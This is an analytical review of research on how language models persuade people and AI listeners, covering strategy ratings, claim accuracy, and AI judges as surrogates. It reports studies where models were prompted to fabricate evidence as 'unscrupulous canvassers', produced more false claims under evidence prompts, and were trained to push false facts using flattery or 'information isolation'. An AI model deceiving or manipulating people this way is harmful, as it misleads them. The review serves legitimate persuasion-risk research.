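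In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le tried to explain their American results by analyzing the conversations. They had GPT-5 mini compare batches of transcripts from contrasting conditions, such as GPT-5 with the plain prompt and GPT-5 with the evidence prompt, and suggest what might explain the difference in persuasion. They merged its suggestions into ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy, and a research assistant checked 100 of them. The human and AI ratings were positively correlated for all ten strategies, though agreement was weaker for some, including hedging.

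For each strategy, the researchers estimated how much more people's attitudes moved, on a five-point scale, when the rating was one point higher. These are four of the results:

| Strategy | Change per rating point | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting an action, such as calling a representative | +0.379 | 0.337 to 0.421 |
| Citing named sources, evidence and numbers | +0.007 | −0.013 to 0.026 |
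| Hedging and admitting trade-offs | −0.117 | −0.152 to −0.082 |
| Challenging or rebutting the person | −0.334 | −0.365 to −0.303 |

It is hard to believe that suggesting someone sign a petition would move them 1.5 points on a five-point scale, but that is the estimated effect of raising the call-to-action rating from 1 to 5 if the table's figures are read as causal effects. On the same reading, a chatbot would be more persuasive if it called for action and avoided rebuttals, and giving evidence would make little difference.

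More likely, the person's reaction affects what the model does. The model has an obvious opportunity to suggest calling a representative once someone begins to agree, and it has something to rebut only when someone objects. In an invented example, 100 receptive people each move 0.8 points and 100 resistant people each move 0.1, whether or not the model suggests an action at the end. The model suggests one to 80 of the receptive people and 10 of the resistant ones. Those who get the suggestion move 0.72 points on average and the others move 0.23, so the suggestion is associated with about half a point more attitude change even though it has no effect.

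The same problem could hide a benefit of citing evidence. If models cite more sources to people who demand proof, and those people are harder to persuade, citing sources will appear not to help even if it does. A five-point rating may also give the same score to an argument with 15 facts and one with 40.

Chen, Kalla and Le got nearly identical estimates when they compared only conversations with the same model and prompt. This rules out differences between models as the source of the associations. It doesn't rule out the person's reaction, because those conversations still differ in who was talking and how the discussion went. The researchers describe the coefficients as associations and call for experiments that assign strategies at random.

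The randomized comparison of prompts challenges the information-density argument more seriously than the near-zero coefficient does. The evidence prompt made GPT-5 cite more evidence but persuade fewer people. Either the additional facts did very little to persuade people, or other changes in the prompt outweighed their effect.

### More claims, and more false ones

In *Levers*, a version of GPT-4o that could search the web scored the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 percent of all claims did. The evidence prompt lowered that share in each of these comparisons:

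| Model | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (Study 3) | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 (Study 3) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 (Study 2) | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 (Study 3) | 82% | 72% |
| Grok-3 (Study 3) | 73% | 45% |

Combining these shares with the claim counts gives a rough estimate of what a person read. The instruction took the newer GPT-4o from about 7 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims per conversation to about 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate.

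A model that has to produce 28 claims may run out of facts it can state accurately, which would make the false claims a by-product of quantity. Alternatively, the false claims may be part of what persuades, since an invented statistic can be more striking than a true one.

In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to act as an unscrupulous canvasser in about 1,840 conversations and to fabricate evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. Compared with the ordinary evidence prompt, this prompt lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not increase persuasion, which was 0.73 points lower (−1.74 to 0.28, p = .157).

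Permission to lie therefore increased this model's persuasive effect by at most about 0.3 points. This is weaker evidence about whether lies persuade, because the model hardly lied more than before. In a conversation with 20 claims, a 2.5-percentage-point drop in accuracy amounts to half an additional false claim. Testing whether lies persuade would require a model that fabricates freely under one prompt and is nearly always accurate under the other.

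Anthropic's prompt that allowed the model to invent evidence may have done well because it mentioned facts and statistics. The comparison in *Levers* is also consistent with this, since both prompts there asked for evidence and allowing the model to invent it gave no advantage.

Other evidence conflicts on whether inaccurate claims persuade people. Across the conditions of Study 3, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with only about 0.01 points more (0.31 − 0.30). This would suggest that only the accurate claims persuaded people. In the debater study, however, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The total number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasion between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, compared with 75 percent for the number of accurate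 claims alone.

Neither project assigned accuracy at random, so the Study 3 figure may partly reflect Grok-3, which made many false claims and was less persuasive than the newer OpenAI models for reasons that could have nothing to do with accuracy. People do seem to be poor at spotting the errors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If readers can't tell which claims are false, the false ones are unlikely to persuade much less than the true ones.

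Researchers could test this by having a second model check each reply before the participant sees it. In a random half of the conversations, this model would replace every false claim with a true one on the same point, so that only the accuracy of the claims would change, not their number.

### Changing the style while keeping the content

To find out whether a strategy persuades by itself, an experiment has to present the same facts in different ways. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, developed a method that largely does this for scientific writing. They had a language model write 30 abstracts for each of 8,485 machine-learning papers, based on the paper's methods and results. Each abstract followed a different persona, from very cautious to very bold, and in the calibration stage it had to be within 15 words of the original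 abstract's length.

An AI judge compared abstracts in pairs and chose the one that made stronger claims. The researchers turned its choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

Here $\pi$ is the strength of a style, so a style of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three quarters of comparisons. When Qiu and colleagues split the 30 personas into two halves and scored the papers separately with each, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.89 on average. Style can evidently vary widely and measurably while the underlying research stays the same.

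The scores measure how strong a text sounds, not whether it changes anyone's mind. Using the same source paper for every version also doesn't guarantee the same content, because a bold writer and a cautious one may pick different results from it. To test persuasion, researchers would need to list the facts in advance and check that every version includes all of them.

Chen and Eger compared emotional and calm rewrites with nearly the same content, but they measured only perceived persuasiveness. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes a related design in which GPT-4o wrote two versions of the same basic appeals, one more polite and one with statistics. Only the polite version isolates style, because adding statistics also changes the content. The listeners in that study were language models.

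Two other studies controlled for length, also with AI listeners, and reached opposite conclusions. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), replacing a persuading model's reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length reduced its success rate only from 65.8 to 62.3 percent. Repeating the conclusion over and over raised it to 70.9 percent. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), models answered questions about pictures while reading additional text. Their accuracy stayed close to 100 percent with neutral paragraphs but fell much more with a single persuasive paragraph of the same length.

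The two results may be compatible, because the filler probably made a stated conclusion look better supported, while the neutral paragraphs had no conclusion to support. Neither result shows how people respond to length.

None of these studies varied the number of facts separately from the style and then measured people's attitudes. One difficulty is that an experiment can't hold everything else constant:

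$$\text{words} = \text{claims} \times \text{words per claim}$$

A 240-word message can present 4 facts in 60 words each or 12 facts in 20 words each. If the 12-fact version is more persuasive, the cause may be the additional facts or the shorter explanations. Using 60 words for each of the 12 facts would make that version 720 words long, so its length could also explain the difference.

An experiment could test all three messages, each written both plainly and as a story, using facts checked beforehand. If 12 facts beat 4 both at the same length and at the same number of words per fact, neither length nor brevity alone could explain the result. If the story and the plain version did equally well with the same facts, the choice between those two strategies would matter mainly because of the facts each tends to include. With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a two-point difference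 between any two of the six messages would take about 1,570 people per message, or about 9,400 in total. The smallest of the three studies in *Levers* had more than twice as many participants.

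## Replacing human participants with AI listeners and judges

An experiment with 9,400 people is expensive, but a language model can read 9,400 messages in an afternoon, so many researchers use models in place of human participants. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) lists two automated approaches among the existing ways to measure persuasion. One uses an AI listener, a model that plays the person being persuaded and reports its opinion. The other uses an AI judge, a model that takes no part in the conversation and scores an argument or picks the better of two.

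### Eleven strategies tested on AI listeners

The fullest comparison of named strategies with no strategy had no human participants. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired each of 1,919 simple facts with a false version. For example, one fact was that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Munich, and the false version was that he worked in Paris. A model wrote a paragraph supporting the false version, either with no named strategy or with one of eleven, such as flattery, appeal to authority, or scarcity (presenting information as rare or exclusive). A listener model then read the paragraph and answered a question about the fact. The attempt succeeded if the listener gave the false answer.

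In this test, each of four models listened to its own messages. These are the success rates for the three smaller models under seven of the twelve prompts:

| Strategy named | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 44.4% | 68.1% |
| Scarcity | 41.6% | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Fluency (clear, memorable wording) | 40.8% | 53.2% | 76.1% |
| Repetition | 26.0% | 55.3% | 73.1% |
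| Argument quality | 31.5% | 41.1% | 64.6% |
| Flattery | 20.8% | 34.1% | 65.5% |
| Information isolation (trust no other source) | 13.2% | 44.2% | 58.6% |

Naming a strategy could make arguments much more or much less persuasive, depending on the strategy. Llama's success rate was 29.0 percent without a named strategy, 41.6 percent with the best one and 13.2 percent with the worst. Five of the eleven strategies beat the baseline for Llama, four for Qwen and seven for Falcon. Some of those differences are tiny, and with 1,919 claims a difference of less than about 3 points could be chance. For GPT-4o, the fourth model, averaging the published results over subjects gives about 19 percent with no strategy, 30 percent with fluency and 7 percent with flattery.

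Ju and colleagues conclude that no single strategy works best everywhere. The differences between models support this well, since repetition raised Qwen's rate by 11 points and lowered Llama's by 3. The differences between subjects are less convincing evidence. On claims about everyday life, Falcon did best with appeals to conformity, at 72.2 percent, but fluency reached 70.2 percent and there were only 161 such claims.

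### Training a model to choose for itself

If the best strategy varies, a model that could pick the right one for each claim should do better than any fixed instruction. Ju and colleagues tried to train the three smaller models to do this. On 3,000 other false claims, they generated messages under different strategies and recorded which ones the listener accepted. They then paired successful messages with failed ones on the same claim and used direct preference optimization, a form of post-training that makes a model more likely to write the preferred text in each pair. In simplified form, the training minimizes

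$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_+}{p_-}\right)$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities the model gives to the successful and the failed message, $\beta$ controls how strongly training responds to the difference, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as $p_+$ rises relative to $p_-$.

The most relevant result is what the trained models did when nobody named a strategy:

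| | Llama | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy named, before training | 29.0% | 44.4% | 68.1% |
| No strategy named, after training | 30.2% | 40.8% | 69.6% |
| Best named strategy, before training | 41.6% | 55.3% | 76.1% |

Two models gained so little that the difference could be due to chance, and Qwen got worse. Telling an untrained model to use its best strategy worked 6 to 15 points better than training it to choose a strategy. That comparison slightly favours naming the strategy, because the best one was chosen after the results were known.

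Training helped more when the prompt named a strategy. It raised success under all eleven strategies for Llama and ten for Falcon, but only four for Qwen. The largest gain was for Llama using flattery, where success rose from 20.8 to 33.5 percent. Ju and colleagues suggest that the trained model was mixing in strengths from other strategies. If so, the higher score is weak evidence about flattery, because the model was no longer using flattery alone.

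Training also changed the models' choice of strategy less than the idea of adaptive choice implies. GPT-4o labelled the messages written without a named strategy, and by its labels Llama used argument quality in 71 percent of them before training and 67 percent afterwards. Llama's use of scarcity, its most successful strategy, rose from 8 to 22 messages out of 1,919.

### What moves an AI listener

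The strategies may not rank the same way with people. Each model heard only its own messages, so a high score might mean that the instruction improved the writing or that this particular model is easily persuaded by that style. In a separate test without named strategies, Ju and colleagues had every model try to persuade every other. Falcon did best against itself and Qwen, while Qwen did best against GPT-4o and Llama. Testing all eleven strategies across the same pairs of models would help show whether a high score came from better writing or from an easily persuaded listener.

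The claims also differed from the policy questions put to people. A question about where a writer worked, for example, has a right answer, and no good evidence supports a false one. This may be why the argument-quality instruction, which asked for sound reasoning supported by evidence, lowered success for Qwen and Falcon, although a similar instruction was the most persuasive one in *Levers*.

Finally, a listener that has just read a paragraph about Roth's years in Paris may answer "Paris" just by echoing the paragraph. Success rates fell for all the models when the researchers rephrased the question, which suggests that some of the apparent changes of belief were shallow. The fluency prompt also included an instruction to repeat the key message if necessary, so its good results may be partly due to repetition.

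Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They built a "naive" persuader that gave no arguments and only repeated that the proposition was true or that it was false. An ordinary AI listener moved 7.6 points further on a 100-point scale with this persuader than with GPT-5. In one conversation about internet censorship, the bare statement shifted the listener by 89 points, compared with less than one point for GPT-5's arguments.

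The researchers then ranked the naive persuader against five recent models, using three kinds of listener. The naive persuader came second of six with the ordinary listener and first with a listener whose prompt also described how beliefs on the topic were connected. It came last with the third listener, which stored its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that a program updates after each message.

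The third listener sounds more sensible, but its resistance to bare statements is partly a result of how it is programmed. It splits each message into separate arguments and adjusts related beliefs accordingly, so a bare statement has little effect on them. An AI judge scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for the ordinary listener's. But when Moore and colleagues compared the listeners' beliefs with those of real people on one proposition, all three had almost the same error. The study therefore gives better evidence that the choice of listener can reverse a ranking than that the third listener's ranking is correct.

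Tests on a perfectly logical artificial listener can give misleading results about persuading people. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, programmed a bot to choose among three policy proposals using only its assigned values and the facts it had received. When persuaders had to discover those values by asking, people succeeded 29 percent of the time and OpenAI's o3 only 6 percent. With human listeners, o3 did better than the human persuaders, although its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the listener's values or views in advance. Because the bot responded only to relevant facts, tests using it would show no benefit from storytelling or flattery, however well they worked on people.

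### Comparing AI listeners with people

The most direct way to check whether AI listeners can replace people is to give both the same messages. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta et al., 2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants gave their opinion on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, gave their opinion again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then simulated each participant, using the person's starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality.

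Five of the six models showed no clear bias in their average final opinion, but averages can hide individual errors because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5 Mini's average was 0.01 points from the human average, yet its opinions differed from those of individual people by an average of 0.82 points. All six models changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts.

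For comparing strategies, the ranking of the comments matters more than the average shift, and the models' rankings had almost no correlation with people's (−0.04 to 0.02). People also disagreed a lot among themselves, with some ranking first a comment that others ranked last, so no listener could have matched every individual closely. Comparing each model's ranking with the average human ranking would be a fairer test.

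The simulations also needed to be given each person's initial opinion. Without it, the models couldn't infer that opinion from the person's demographics and personality, and they got the final opinion wrong too. This is a particular problem for simulations with many rounds. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies networks in which one AI agent tries to change the beliefs of others, and follows how its influence spreads or fades. There, each round begins with the opinions the last one produced. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may build up until the agents' opinions no longer resemble those of any real group.

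*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* used a larger set of real changes of mind. On Change My View, a person who starts a discussion can publicly mark a reply that changed their opinion. The researchers paired 3,016 marked replies with unmarked ones from the same discussions, and asked eight models to judge, as the original poster, whether each reply had changed their view. The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and their kappas ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. GPT-5.5 did best. Perfect agreement is impossible because an unmarked reply may still have had some influence.

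The mistakes followed a pattern that could distort a comparison of strategies. Replies that used different words from the original post, a rough sign of new content, were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. A test with AI listeners might therefore underestimate the effect of an instruction to offer new facts. Replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility persuaded people 57 percent of the time and the models 66 percent. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42 percent of the time and the models 24 percent, but there were only about 60 of these replies.

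The wording of the question affected which strategy looked better. When the models played the original poster, purely logical replies had a success rate of 50.1 percent, compared with 49.1 percent for replies combining emotion and credibility. The researchers then asked the same models to predict, as outside observers, whether the poster would be persuaded. Success rates fell by at least 23.5 points for every combination that included logic and by at most 19.7 points for those without it, so the replies combining emotion and credibility came out ahead.

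*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but not consistently their size, in a survey experiment about how accurate information seems. Getting the direction right may be enough to detect a large effect, but it is much less useful for comparing two strategies that both persuade people and differ by only two points.

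### How well AI judges pick the stronger argument

An AI judge avoids some of these problems because it doesn't have to simulate a person's opinions. It still has to give higher ratings to the arguments that change people's minds, and in 2024 Anthropic's models did this poorly.

*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* gave five models an easier task, choosing which of two replies on Change My View had changed the poster's mind. Shown both replies together, the models tended to choose the second regardless of content, so the researchers had them score each reply separately. The table gives the range of accuracy across the five models on 807 pairs, where guessing would score 50 percent:

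| What the judge did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scored the reply alone | 54–57% |
| Also saw the original post | 59–62% |
| Analysed six strategies, then averaged the six scores | 61–63% |
| Analysed six strategies, with a small trained network combining the scores | 61–65% |

Judges that saw only the messages did barely better than guessing. Considering strategies helped, but much of the improvement came from seeing the post that the reply was answering. The best strategy-based method scored between 1 and 6 points higher than judges that had the post. It also had an advantage over ordinary judges because its network had been trained on 2,746 pairs with known human outcomes.

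The same advantage complicates the results on Anthropic's data. The trained method's typical error in predicting readers' ratings was 0.82 points on the seven-point scale, compared with about 1.5 for directly prompting a model. But most of Anthropic's readers moved by one point or not at all, and a network trained on their ratings could learn that pattern without learning anything about strategies. Results on a second dataset suggest that this kind of learning matters a lot. The typical error in predicting how much people gave to charity fell from more than 100 to less than 5, which mainly reflects how far off the untrained models were about the usual size of a donation.

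AI judges agree with people more closely when the people are also rating arguments. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 models make 13,952 comparisons of arguments on their logic, rhetoric and contribution to resolving a disagreement. The best model's agreement with crowdworkers had a kappa of 0.49. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so this can't be compared with the agreement between two people. When Ocampo and colleagues repeated the test, the models changed their answers in fewer than 8 percent of cases. *MA²P* (2026) reports a similar weighted kappa, 0.55, between GPT-4o-mini and two master's students who judged which of two AI persuaders was better.

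Given those figures, AI judges are reasonable substitutes for human raters in some studies. Their ratings still can't replace measuring attitude change, because even human ratings are a poor guide to which of two similar messages will change more minds.

The reward model in *Levers* is the strongest case for an AI judge. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on measured changes in people's attitudes, and using it to choose among drafts made the Llama models more persuasive to new participants. But it compared only drafts written under the same prompt, so nobody yet knows whether it could predict which strategy prompt would work best.
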